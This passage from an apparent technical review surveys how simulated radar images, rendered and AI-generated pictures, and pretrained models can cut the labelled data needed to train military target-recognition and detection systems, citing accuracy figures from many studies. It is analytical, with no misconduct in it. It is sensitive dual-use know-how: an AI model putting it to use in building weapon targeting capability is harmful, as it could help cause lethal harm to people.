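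Training on both sets together gave 87.9 percent. The team attributes the small gain to the simulators making different errors, so that their combined images cover more of what a real radar records. This is plausible, since MOCEM's image was closer to the measurement in some parts of a vehicle and Salsa's was closer in others. But using both sets also doubled the number of simulated images, which may account for some of the gain.

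Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, examined simulation speed and the effect of the ground. Salsa generated 21,600 images in about seven minutes on one graphics card. Training on these images gave accuracy no lower than training on those made with a far denser bundle of rays, which took seven hours to generate. Training a network took longer than generating its data, and the paper concludes that "generating and labelling the datasets is no longer a bottleneck".

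Networks scored higher when their simulated training images included waves that bounce between the vehicle and the ground, especially if the ground was rough. Without these reflections, they scored 78 percent on MSTAR. Adding perfectly flat ground raised the score to only 79 percent, while rough ground raised it to between 82 and 86 percent, depending on the shape of the surface. A smooth surface and the side of a hull form a corner that sends a strong, sharply directed echo back to the radar, and roughness weakens this echo. The wetness of the simulated soil made little difference.

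The team then mixed nine kinds of rough ground in the training data. This gave 87 percent, about as good as the best single surface, and didn't require knowing which surface was right.

| Study | Simulated training images | Measured test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021 | SAMPLE, matched to the measured vehicles | SAMPLE, aligned with the simulations | 91%, almost 95% with averaging |
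| Camus and colleagues, 2022, repeat of that test | SAMPLE | SAMPLE, not aligned, with extra vehicle variants | 49%, or 66% with random shifts |
| Camus and colleagues, 2022 | MOCEM, internet models | MSTAR, ten types | 75% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2025 | MOCEM and Salsa, internet models | MSTAR, ten types | 88% |
| Camus and colleagues, 2026 | Salsa, internet models, nine kinds of ground | MSTAR, ten types | 87% |

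### What if the vehicle is new?

The notes and photographs that SAMPLE's makers had would not be available for an adversary's new vehicle, so the scores on SAMPLE are weak evidence for that case. The French results are more relevant because the team did not correct its models to match the test vehicles. It recognised the bulldozer in 82 percent of images in 2022, despite the wrong width and the raised blade, and in 99 percent in 2025.

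But a bulldozer doesn't look much like any of the other nine vehicles. The T-62 and T-72 are similar tanks, and the 2025 networks mistook a fifth of the T-72 images for T-62s. When the team counted both as "main battle tank", overall accuracy rose to 92 percent. An army that wants to attack any tank can accept this confusion if only its adversary has tanks like these. If it or an ally uses a similar tank, it needs a more precise classifier, and probably a more precise 3D model.

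Anyone can download a 3D model of a T-72 because the tank is decades old and widely photographed. For a new vehicle, somebody would have to build the model from whatever pictures were available and guess at the materials and hidden parts. The SAMPLE paper suggests testing how much such guesses matter by gradually making the 3D models match the real vehicles less closely and measuring how accuracy changes.

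The French methods may also have become tuned to MSTAR. The team has used the same test images since 2022 to compare training methods, simulators and ground surfaces, and the settings chosen this way may do less well on other images. Camus and colleagues reply that they got similar results on a separate set of measurements, with different vehicles, radar and angles, and that the people who made the simulations and trained the networks never saw the test images. This is the right kind of check, but the paper gives no figures for it.

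### Clutter and unknown vehicles

Shaya's test with blanked-out vehicles showed that a network trained on measured images can identify most MSTAR vehicles from the ground around them. ADASCA's simulated images remove this clue by surrounding every vehicle with random clutter. A score of 87 percent after training on simulated images is therefore better evidence that a network recognises vehicles than the same score after training on MSTAR's own images would be.

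That score is still for vehicles in the open, mostly on the same grassland. To test other kinds of ground, Camus and colleagues had to simulate the test images too, and they altered them to imitate the difference between simulated and measured images. Networks trained on nine kinds of ground scored 94 percent on these images, about 4 points more than networks trained on one kind and tested on another. The result supports varying the ground in training, but the test images came from the same simulator as the training images. The team has not yet added trees and bushes to Salsa's scenes or turned the vehicles' turrets.

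Finding vehicles in a larger scene is a separate task. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), from the same French research effort, reports almost 90 percent accuracy in detecting real vehicles after training on MOCEM images. The researchers lacked suitable measured scenes for the test, so they pasted measured vehicles into measured backgrounds. They added simulated houses and trees to some scenes to check that the software wasn't just detecting anything that had been pasted in. The test was a reasonable substitute, but it didn't reproduce the shadows that real trees cast on vehicles or the reflections between vehicles and nearby walls.

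A recogniser in the field will also encounter vehicles that nobody simulated. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) extended SAMPLE with the remaining public MSTAR vehicles so that researchers could test how recognisers handle them. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) used an extended set of this kind to test whether networks could recognise ten types and reject others, some of which had never appeared in training.

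A network trained only on simulated images classified 43 percent of the known vehicles correctly. Adding 250 measured images, about 19 for each type in the training set, raised this to 86 percent. The measured images also improved the rejection of unknown vehicles. In comparisons between a random unknown vehicle and a random known one, the network trained only on simulations gave the unknown one the weaker response 82 percent of the time. Adding the measured images raised this to 91 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

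Averaging 25 networks raised accuracy on known vehicles to 92 percent when the training data included the measured images. Without those images, averaging lowered accuracy to 35 percent, probably because the networks made the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

These results seem to contradict the French ones, in which networks trained entirely on simulations scored twice as high. But Flynn and colleagues did not use ADASCA's combination of randomised radar conditions and adversarial training. The French MSTAR tests also did not include unknown vehicles, so they don't test whether ADASCA would reject them better. Camus and colleagues argue that measured images are more useful for adjusting a simulation and checking the result than for training. Flynn's experiment suggests that a few hundred measured images can turn a poor recogniser into a fairly good one when the developer uses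 a simpler training method.

Simulated images can also replace only some of the measured ones. Raeker, Hill and colleagues reported in 2023 that high-quality simulated images cut the measured data needed for the same accuracy by more than half. Partial replacement may be the more realistic use for an army that can record a vehicle a few times but not from every angle.

### Newer radars

The radar that collected the MSTAR images flew in the 1990s. According to the survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), the statistics of radar images are highly sensitive to changes in sensor, resolution and viewing angle. In principle, simulation can adapt to such changes better than an archive of measured images can, because an engineer can enter the new radar's properties and recompute all the images.

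In *SynSAR*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated radar images for Umbra and Capella, two commercial satellite constellations with resolutions from about 25 centimetres to 1.4 metres. The images show whole landscapes with buildings, trees, roads and vehicles. The team trained networks only on these images and tested them on real ones. The tasks were civilian, so the results bear only indirectly on target recognition.

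Simulated images worked best for matching a radar image to an ordinary photograph of the same place. All five matching programs in the study performed better after training on simulations than on real pairs of images. Matching depends mainly on where echoes appear in the radar image, which follows from geometry, and the simulator also provides the exact points that correspond in the two images.

Training on simulated images gave better estimates of building height than training on real images from another city, but worse estimates than training on real images from the same city. The simulations did worst at mapping land cover. On a 0-to-100 scale of how well the predicted areas overlap the true ones, training on simulations scored 23, while training the same network on real images scored 31 to 37. The gap was widest for farmland and water.

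Recognising a vehicle depends on both the position and the strength of its echoes, so good results in matching don't necessarily carry over to recognition. The team also built digital copies of 60 small areas of Amsterdam and compared simulated images with real ones taken from the same direction. The correlation was 0.37, a moderate agreement on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The simulations did reflect the direction of the radar, since their correlation with real images from the opposite side was slightly negative. The researchers also adapted an image generator to turn aerial photographs into radar images, but its output showed almost no correlation with either view because the generator had no information about where the radar was.

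Adding simulated images helped land-cover mapping most when real ones were scarce. They raised the score by 6.8 points when added to 1 percent of the real training set, about 43 images, and by 2.5 points when added to 5 percent. With a quarter or more of the real images, the researchers detected no gain.

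## Can rendered or generated pictures replace camera footage?

Simulating a camera picture requires guessing the lighting, whereas a radar provides its own illumination. A thermal image also depends on how long the vehicle's engine has been running. But film studios and game companies, and more recently AI companies, have built excellent tools for making artificial pictures. Developers of target recognisers use both kinds of tool, either rendering a three-dimensional model of the vehicle in a virtual scene or producing a picture of it with an image generator.

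### What each method controls

To render a picture, the developer places the 3D model in a scene and sets the camera position and lighting, and the program calculates the colour of every pixel. Researchers at TNO did this in Blender, a free 3D program, using 100 panoramic photographs as surroundings. Heslinga and colleagues describe virtual cameras 10 to 100 metres from the vehicle, viewing it from any direction, with several paint schemes and arrangements of equipment. As in radar simulation, the labels require no extra work, and they include the vehicle's exact position.

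Rendering gives exact control over geometry, but only for vehicles that somebody has modelled. The images also lack any details that nobody thought to add. Rendered images tend to have less fine texture than photographs, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from TNO and the Swedish Defence Research Agency.

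Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to leave a picture that fits a text description. They are trained on huge numbers of photographs, so they can add dust, haze and evening light without anyone having to model these effects. But few of those photographs showed military equipment. A generator can draw a plausible four-wheeled armoured car and still get a particular type wrong, so developers first fine-tune it on a few photographs of that type. The developers know the type label because they asked for that vehicle, but another model has to find the vehicle in the picture and draw a box around it.

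Generators also get details wrong. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used generators to add camouflage to real photographs of military vehicles. When asked for netting, a generator enlarged the gun barrel in one picture and removed it in another. The barrel helps to distinguish a howitzer from a personnel carrier, so a recogniser trained on such pictures can learn the wrong features even though the labels are correct. The team found and discarded pictures with these errors, but this checking offsets some of the labour that generation was supposed to save.

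A generated picture also contains no new observation of the vehicle. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Researchers trained some classifiers on its output and others on suitable real photographs from the generator's training data. The classifiers trained on generated pictures did consistently worse.

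### Fifteen vehicle types and a few photographs

The most direct test of generated pictures for military recognition came out in April 2026. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), also from TNO, covered 15 vehicle types, including the Leopard, Abrams and T-90 tanks, four armoured personnel carriers, three self-propelled howitzers, two scout cars and two trucks. The team collected 959 photographs from the web and kept 449 for the final test and 150 for choosing the best version of each detector. That left 24 training photographs per type, and some experiments used only eight per type.

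For each type, the team adapted the generator FLUX to the eight or 24 photographs and used it to generate 150 pictures. The team also took 150 renders per type from TNO's Blender collection, then trained the same detector on different combinations of photographs, renders and generated pictures.

The results are in mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for detectors, where a perfect detector scores 100. Average precision is a detector's precision averaged over all the levels of recall it reaches at different thresholds, and mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all vehicle types. Here, a detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A stricter version averages the results for required overlaps from 50 to 95 percent.

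| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Renders only | 26.6 | 26.6 |
| Generated pictures only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Photographs and generated pictures | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Photographs and renders | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The second row overstates what generated pictures can do alone, because the generator had trained on the same eight or 24 real photographs. The generated pictures were still a worse training set than those photographs. Only the renders involved no real photographs of the vehicles in training, and they did worst.

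Yet the renders were the better supplement to photographs. With eight photographs per type, adding renders raised the score by 15 points, while adding generated pictures raised it by eight. Fokkinga and colleagues think this is because the renders covered more viewpoints. FLUX tended to show vehicles from the front or slightly to one side, even when the description specified another angle. The team tried to correct this by giving FLUX the outlines of rendered vehicles to fill in. With eight photographs per type, pictures made this way raised the score for photographs, renders and generated pictures together from 79.1 to 82.7. With 24, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The outlines came from 3D models, so this method loses a generator's main advantage, which is not needing them.

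Most of the test photographs were close-ups in which the detectors had little trouble finding the vehicles, so the extra pictures mainly helped to tell similar types apart. In this respect the test was easier than the task of a drone that must first find a tank a kilometre away. The eight-photograph condition also relied on another ten real photographs per type, which the team used to choose the best version of each detector.

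### Variety and realism

TNO's earlier experiments support spending a limited budget on more varied pictures rather than more lifelike ones. Heslinga and colleagues started with renders of four vehicle types and reduced one kind of variation at a time, for example by using only one paint scheme, four viewing directions, or four backgrounds instead of 100. Every reduction lowered the score on real photographs.

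The team then extended the task to the 15 types, with 800 renders of each. A detector trained only on these scored 33.8, which the team considered too low for practical use. Adding two real photographs per type raised the score to 55.9, and adding 24 raised it to 76.2. A less varied set of the same size did substantially worse on its own and was still worse with real photographs added, so the benefit came from the variety of the renders rather than their number.

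The team tested realism in other fields, including sonar, but not in these vehicle experiments. In the sonar work, it trained a classifier to distinguish simulated dummy bombs from real clutter on the seabed. The classifier did almost as well on real dummies as on simulated ones when it used sonar images, but much worse on the real ones when it used a breakdown of the same echoes by frequency. A simulation can be realistic enough for one classifier and not for another, depending on which features of the data the classifier uses.

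Hofmeijer and colleagues report that several studies found variety more effective than visual realism. Stein's camouflage experiment shows that realism can also help. A detector trained on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles scored 86.6 on similar photographs, by the stricter measure, but 56.8 on camouflaged vehicles. Drawing plain black bars across the training photographs raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6. Adding camouflage with the better of two generators raised it to 69.9. Partly hiding the vehicles, without any realism, was therefore enough to achieve nearly half of the gain.

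The benefit of realism depended on whether the generator could draw the type of camouflage accurately. For vehicles covered in branches and leaves, the black bars raised the score from 54.1 to 58.6, and generated foliage raised it to 74.2. The generator was initially least useful for multispectral camouflage, a specialised covering that was the hardest type to find in real photographs. Its first pictures lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. The team then fine-tuned the generator on 14 real examples. When the new pictures made up half of the training set, the score for multispectral camouflage rose to 79.8, but performance across all types of camouflage fell to 64.9.

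### Heat signatures

Thermal images are scarcer than photographs, which makes artificial ones more attractive, but they are also harder to produce artificially. A colour photograph of a parked truck doesn't show whether the engine is warm, whether the truck stood in the sun all morning or how much heat the road has stored. A program that turns colour pictures into thermal ones has to infer the missing temperatures from patterns in its training data.

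*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful such guesses are. The researchers trained detectors on thermal images from three collections of drone footage, mostly of civilian traffic, and tested them on two other collections, one similar to the training footage and one filmed by drones flying much lower. The table gives the stricter score.

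| Added to the training data | Similar footage | Low-altitude footage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Colour pictures from the new collection, turned grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Grey pictures and the best artificial thermal ones | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real thermal images from the new collection | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The best combinations closed about 70 percent of the gap to real thermal images on the similar footage and 60 percent on the low-altitude footage. Much of that gain came from turning the colour pictures grey, which shows the detector the new roads, backgrounds and vehicle sizes but adds no information about heat. One generator lowered the score by 4.5 points on both collections because it sometimes shifted the vehicles while changing their colours, so the boxes copied from the original pictures no longer fitted.

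Rendered thermal targets have a different fault. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, put 3D models of small drones in front of generated backgrounds and made them glow. The artificial drones were nearly uniform bright shapes, while real ones have hot motors and cooler arms. A measure of sharp brightness changes was more than four times as high for the real drones. The simulation also left out the automatic contrast stretching that thermal cameras apply to each scene, which differs between makes.

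The team, from the Estonian company Marduk Technologies and TNO, trained detectors on 20,000 of these pictures. The best overall detector scored 46.3 on real thermal images by the stricter measure. It scored 69.8 after training on just 100 real images, and 71.3 after training on the artificial pictures and then the real ones. That 1.5-point gain is small, and the team did not repeat the runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.

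The detector trained only on artificial pictures scored much higher by the looser measure, reaching 88.0, compared with 97.2 using the 100 real images. It often found the drone but drew the box inaccurately. Training without real images of the target worked better here than in the other recent tests, but the task was simple. Every test image contained exactly one drone, there was only one type of target, and there were no birds to cause false alarms.

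### When extra pictures do harm

The defence software company Systematic has published its own test, in which the benefit of rendered pictures shrank and then reversed. Berndt's *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce* describes how the company rendered 420 pictures of trucks, tanks and air-defence missile systems to match 420 real images that people had labelled. Systematic trained detectors on different mixtures of the two and tested them on 320 other real images.

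Berndt summarises the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low. A detector with 97 percent precision and 48 percent recall has an F1 of about 65 percent, although the ordinary average of the two is over 72 percent.

With 5 percent of the real data, or 21 images, adding all the renders raised recall from 20 to 41 percent and F1 from 32 to 57 percent. With 10 percent, recall rose from 23 to 38 percent and F1 from 35 to 53 percent. The renders still improved F1 when the company used a quarter or half of its real images, though precision fell a little. With all 420 real images, the renders raised precision to 97 percent but cut recall to 48 percent, and F1 fell from 76 to 65 percent.

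Adding rendered images can make a detector worse because training minimises the average error over all the examples, whether real or rendered. A detector trained on only 21 real images has not seen most views of most vehicles, and renders provide them. Renders also push the detector towards features that only renders have, but the new views matter more. With 420 real images, the detector already has most of the useful views, while half of the combined training set still looks unlike the test images. The detector may then give real vehicles lower confidence scores. Vehicles that drop below the threshold count as missed, and the few detections left are nearly all correct, which matches the pattern Berndt reports. If this explanation is right, lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost recall.

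In Systematic's tests, training on 42 real images plus renders gave lower recall than training on 21 plus renders, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The company also trained a detector on renders alone but published no score for it.

There is also no fixed number of real images at which renders start to do harm. TNO had 360 photographs, almost as many as Systematic, and renders still improved the result by about five points. But TNO's photographs covered 15 types, so each type had only 24 and was still short of examples.

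Whether artificial pictures help also depends on the detector. In *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection*, Li, Mandakolathur and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of artificial picture to a full set of 10,756 real drone images of mines. One detector's score rose from 71.4 to 76.3, while another's fell from 73.1 to 69.8.

### How to mix them

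Li and colleagues also replaced real images with artificial ones while keeping the total constant. Replacing half of the real images with renders lowered either detector's score by less than three points, and the team concluded that artificial images can replace up to half of a real set. The experiment doesn't quite show that, because none of its 16 training sets consisted of only half the real images. The detectors might have scored nearly as well on the remaining real images without the renders. This is quite possible because the collection contains each view in eleven blends of colour and heat, so removing half of the images doesn't necessarily remove half of the views.

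Replacing all the real images had a much larger effect, with the detectors scoring 36.5 and 23.0. The renders did worst where the mines were smallest in the picture. Averaged over both detectors, the score after training on renders alone fell from 51.8 at a height of 5 metres to 10.5 at 20 metres, while the score after training on real images fell from 85.7 to 59.7. For small anti-personnel mines, detectors trained on renders alone scored 6.9, compared with 48.3 for those trained on real images. A weapon that searches from the air also has to find small, distant objects, so TNO's tests on close-up photographs probably overstate how useful renders would be for it.

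The best proportion of artificial to real pictures differs between tasks. Stein and colleagues got their best overall results with 25 percent artificial pictures, repeating the real photographs to make up the other 75 percent. Fokkinga and colleagues gave each source equal weight. Liiv and colleagues trained on artificial pictures first and real ones afterwards, whereas Heslinga and colleagues mixed the two throughout to make the detector less likely to overfit to the renders. No study has compared all these choices on the same military images. A developer therefore has to try several mixtures and needs to keep some of the scarce real images out of training to compare them.

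Nobody has fully explained why a few real images help so much. *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training* (2025) reports that adding less than 10 percent of real images to a rendered set halved the error rate of image classifiers. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that real images correct a model's reliance on features that identify an object in artificial pictures but not in reality. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on artificial ones mainly in their later stages, which combine simple features into whole objects. A few real images might be enough to adjust those stages.

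In these tests, artificial pictures made a small set of real photographs more useful but did not replace it. In the April 2026 study, the detector scored 82.7 when trained on eight photographs per type, 2,250 renders and 2,250 generated pictures that followed rendered outlines. It scored 83.1 when trained on 24 photographs per type and no artificial pictures. The 4,500 artificial pictures therefore improved the score about as much as adding 240 photographs from the web.

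Finding photographs of a Leopard or a T-90 takes an afternoon, so artificial pictures save little work. They are more useful for a vehicle that appears in only a handful of photographs, if those are enough to build a good 3D model. There is little evidence on whether they work for a vehicle that nobody has photographed. Heslinga and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which a recogniser trained only on computed infrared images of ships reached high precision and recall on real ones, but ships at sea have a simpler background than tanks in a wood. TNO's detector trained on renders alone scored 26.6 on well-known vehicles, and one trained on renders of a guessed 3D model would probably do worse.

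## How many labels do pretrained models save?

Unlike artificial images, which add examples of the target, pretraining reduces the number of examples a model needs. The developer takes a model already trained on a large general collection of images and adapts it with a small labelled set. For several radar mapping tasks, this has cut the number of labels needed by 50 to 90 percent compared with training from scratch. The saving varies more for vehicle recognition, and depends largely on how closely the pretraining images resemble those the sensor will record.

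### What a model can learn without labels

A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has to learn everything from its labelled examples, including how to pick out edges and how to tell a shadow from an object. Very little of this is specific to tanks, and a model can learn most of it from unlabelled images.

One common method hides patches of a picture and trains the model to fill them in, which it can do well only if its weights capture how shapes and parts usually fit together. Another adjusts the weights until the model gives similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, for example one cropped and one blurred. A third trains the model to produce similar outputs for a picture and its caption. OpenAI used this method to train CLIP, published in 2021, on 400 million pictures with their accompanying text.

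After pretraining, the model turns any picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. Pictures with similar content should get similar lists. A small labelled set then ties the features to target types. In the simplest version, software gives a new picture the same label as the labelled picture with the closest features. Developers can also train one extra layer that converts features into types. For a model with 86 million weights and 40 vehicle types, that layer has only about 30,000 weights, so developers need labels to train only a small fraction of the total.

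A few labels are enough if the pretrained model's features already clearly separate the types, such as T-72s and fuel trucks. If the features overlap, the developer has to change the model itself, which takes more labels.

Fine-tuning is the further training of some or all of a pretrained model's weights on labelled examples of the targets. Few-shot recognition means recognising a type of target from only a handful of labelled examples, with or without fine-tuning. Some models can also detect objects from a text description: the user types a word such as "tank" and the model searches the image for matching parts. Researchers call this zero-shot because the developer supplies no labelled examples, although the captioned pictures used in pretraining may well have included tanks. A large pretrained model can also draft labels for people to check, and the developer then trains an ordinary detector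 on them.

### Radar accuracy by number of labels

The clearest figures for vehicles come from *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It starts with DINOv2, a widely used model pretrained on unlabelled web pictures. Without further training, DINOv2 grouped the radar images in the SAMPLE dataset by whether they were simulated or measured rather than by vehicle. Much larger models pretrained on photographs did only slightly better on radar images. A version pretrained on satellite photographs did worse than one pretrained on web pictures, perhaps because a model learns more about landscapes than about objects from satellite photographs.

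Inkawhich then continued DINOv2's pretraining on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images from other collections, many showing ships. Another version also trained on about 68,000 images from the Chinese vehicle dataset ATRNet-STAR, without their labels. The table shows how accurately each version identified ATRNet-STAR's 40 vehicle types after fine-tuning on different numbers of labelled images. Random guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

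| Labelled images per type | Pretrained on web pictures | Plus other radar images | Plus unlabelled images from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8% | 22.1% | 51.7% |
| 25 | 25.3% | 34.2% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 61.5% | 60.5% | 82.7% |
| 250 | 82.7% | 79.6% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 96.1% |
| All (about 1,700) | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.4% |

Pretraining on radar images of other things helped only when labels were very scarce, while pretraining on unlabelled images from the same dataset helped throughout. With ten labels per type, the model pretrained on those unlabelled images was as accurate as the other two were with between 50 and 100. The saving was proportionally smaller at higher accuracy, where the model needed 100 labels to match the others' results with 250, and 250 to match their results with about 500.

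The gain in percentage points shrinks as labels accumulate, but the best version's error stays at roughly half that of the web-picture version for every number of labels. This fits the finding by Hestness and colleagues that a better model usually lowers the whole error curve without making it steeper. Pretraining of this kind therefore doesn't remove the need for labels. With ten labels per type, even the best version was wrong about almost half of the vehicles.

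A military that has recorded an adversary's vehicles but lacks analysts to identify them could benefit in the same way. It would still need the recordings, which are often the scarcer item. Somebody would also have to find the vehicles in them, because each image in this experiment was already cropped to a single vehicle.

Pretraining also helped little in unfamiliar surroundings. When the labelled images showed vehicles in simple scenes and the test scenes were more complex, the version pretrained on web pictures scored 23 percent after fine-tuning, and the version pretrained on other radar images scored 27 percent. The version pretrained on unlabelled images from the same dataset reached 48 percent, but those images included some of the test images, an advantage that a weapon entering new territory would not have. An army that has already flown its radar over the area could, however, adapt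 a model this way before anyone labels the recordings.

A French team, Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues, reported a much higher few-shot score in *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification* (2025). They pretrained a model on a different radar dataset and reached 95.9 percent on MSTAR with ten labelled images per type, better than an ordinary network trained specifically for the task. This used a hundred labels in all, compared with a few thousand in the usual MSTAR training set. But MSTAR has only ten types, and its training and test images are very similar. ATRNet-STAR has four times as many types in more varied conditions, which probably explains most of the difference between 95.9 percent and Inkawhich's 22 to 52 percent.

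### Recognition without any labels

The arms maker Lockheed Martin and the satellite-imagery company Bedrock Research have described a way to recognise rare military targets in radar images without any labels. In *Knowledge Without Learning* (2025), Garza, Hellstern and colleagues cut 734 images from Umbra's radar satellites into 132,508 tiles. They took a model pretrained on ordinary pictures and satellite photographs and trained it further to fill in hidden parts of the tiles.

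The team then ran images of about 1,000 ships from a public dataset and 70 hand-picked images of military ships through the model. Software reduced the features of each ship to a point on a flat map and grouped points that lay close together. Most of the points for military ships lay apart from the others, though a few were mixed in with them. The groups were usually clearest when the team added blank borders to small images instead of stretching them, because stretching distorts the speckle in a radar image.

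"Zero-shot" here means that the software grouped the ships without labels. It didn't name the groups, and people had to know which ships were military to see that they had separated. Five scores measure how compact and distinct the groups were. The radar model did best on the distance-based scores, while models never trained on radar images did better on the density-based ones. The team reported no recall, precision or false-alarm rate, so the results don't show how many warships such a system would miss or how many ferries it would mistake for warships.

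The military ships also came from particular ports, and the team cropped them itself, whereas the public dataset supplied boxes for the other ships. Differences in surroundings or cropping might therefore explain some of the separation. Grouping could still save a good deal of labelling work. An analyst who recognises a few ships in a group could label the whole group and then correct the exceptions. Garza and colleagues propose using the groups as starting labels in much this way.

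### Compared with training from scratch

Neither Inkawhich's comparison of label numbers nor the Lockheed Martin study included a model trained from scratch. Studies of satellite mapping have included one, though they concern land and water instead of vehicles. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) pretrained a model on images from Sentinel-1, a European radar satellite, and tested it on four tasks, including mapping land cover and floods. On two tasks, the pretrained model needed 10 to 25 percent of the labels to match a model trained from scratch on all of them. On the other two, it needed 25 to 50 percent. If the same proportions held, a project that would otherwise need 10,000 labels would need 1,000 to 5,000.

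The benefit can also be slight. In *SAR-TS-BERT* (2026), a study of crop mapping with repeated radar images, pretraining raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the model had 1 percent of the labels and by 2.0 points when it had 5 percent. Pretraining used every image in the dataset, so even a large supply of unlabelled images from the area being mapped doesn't guarantee that pretraining will save many labels.

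For thermal images, published results give more evidence about which pretraining method works best than about how many labels pretraining saves. *DuGI-MAE* (2025) introduced Inf-590K, a large collection of infrared images, and used it to pretrain a detector for people, cars and other objects in street scenes. The detector scored 59.1 in mean average precision, compared with 57.1 for an earlier method pretrained on the same images. Both methods used the same labelled set, so the comparison can't show how many labels either would save.

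### Naming a target in words

A weapon that could find any vehicle from its name would need no labelled examples of that vehicle. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this with photographs of eight classes of military vehicle. The team, from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, used a general detector to find vehicles and a vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, to name them.

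GPT-4o was right about 74 percent of the time at 1,000 metres and 73 percent at 2,000 when it had a list of possible names and had to describe the vehicle before choosing. Its accuracy fell to 36 percent between 3,000 and 5,000 metres. The best openly available model in the test scored 68, 58 and 21 percent over the same distances. These scores are high for models not trained on the dataset, and they count against the view that every target class needs thousands of labels. The results are also old, because much stronger models have replaced all of those tested.

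Large models can make errors that a simple classifier would not. In a simulated desert scene with added rain, GPT-4o labelled a tank as a boat, and its output gave a curved hull and surrounding water as the reasons. The vision-language models also outperformed the general detector by less on thermal images than on colour or greyscale ones.

Detectors that find objects from text descriptions work much less well on images taken from above. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 objects in 80 categories. The detectors had been trained mainly on pictures taken from the ground, which show a car's wheels and sides. The best detector found 24.7 percent of the objects, and 31 percent of its detections were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 27.6 percent.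 Two detectors designed for speed each found at most 2 percent of the objects.

Tsourveloudis attributes the poor results mainly to confusion between similar categories, such as "oil tanker" and "liquid cargo ship". When one detector, Grounding DINO, was given all 80 names, it found only 218 objects. Giving it only the names of categories present in each image raised its F1 score from 0.5 to as much as 7.4 percent. It still missed 96 percent of the objects, so the unfamiliar aerial view must account for much of the failure. Adding "aerial view of" to each name made it report fewer objects, with a precision of 93 percent and a recall of 2 percent.

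Words are also a poor way to tell similar vehicles apart. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* pairs each radar image with a short description. Apart from the name, the descriptions of the T-62 and T-72 are identical ("a tracked medium main battle tank"), as are those of the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers. Someone would have to describe the visible differences in words that the model can match to an image, or supply labelled examples.

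Pretrained models work less easily with thermal images and distant targets. *Thermal-Det* (2026) points out that the detectors that accept text descriptions were trained mostly on colour pictures, which makes them hard to use directly on thermal images. Pretraining on thermal images doesn't necessarily help. ImageBind, a model from Facebook's AI researchers, was trained on thermal images taken at close range. According to the review *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), these differ so much from images of dim, distant targets that the model is hard to apply to such targets directly. Developers of software for distant targets usually skip pretraining because they lack large infrared datasets. Even in ordinary pictures, the model in *DroneGround* (2026), which describes what small drones are carrying, couldn't reliably identify loads that covered only a few pixels.

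### Machine-drafted labels

A large model that is too slow or unreliable to guide a weapon may still be useful for labelling training data. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues used detectors prompted with text descriptions to label four public datasets, then trained small detectors on the results. The datasets contain 3.4 million labelled objects. Drawing a box around each one by hand, at seven seconds per box, would take about 6,700 hours, and a labelling service would charge about $124,000. The fastest large model took 1.27 hours and used $1.18 of computing.

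On several of the datasets, the small detectors did about as well when trained on machine labels as on human ones. The quality of the machine labels varied with the pictures. Their best F1 score against human labels, on a 0-to-100 scale, was 78.5 for 20 common categories in web photographs, 49.9 for driving scenes and 21.5 for a set with 1,203 categories.

Griffin and colleagues also warn against keeping only the large model's highest-confidence labels. This reduces false labels but leaves many objects unmarked, so a detector trained on the remaining labels could miss targets.

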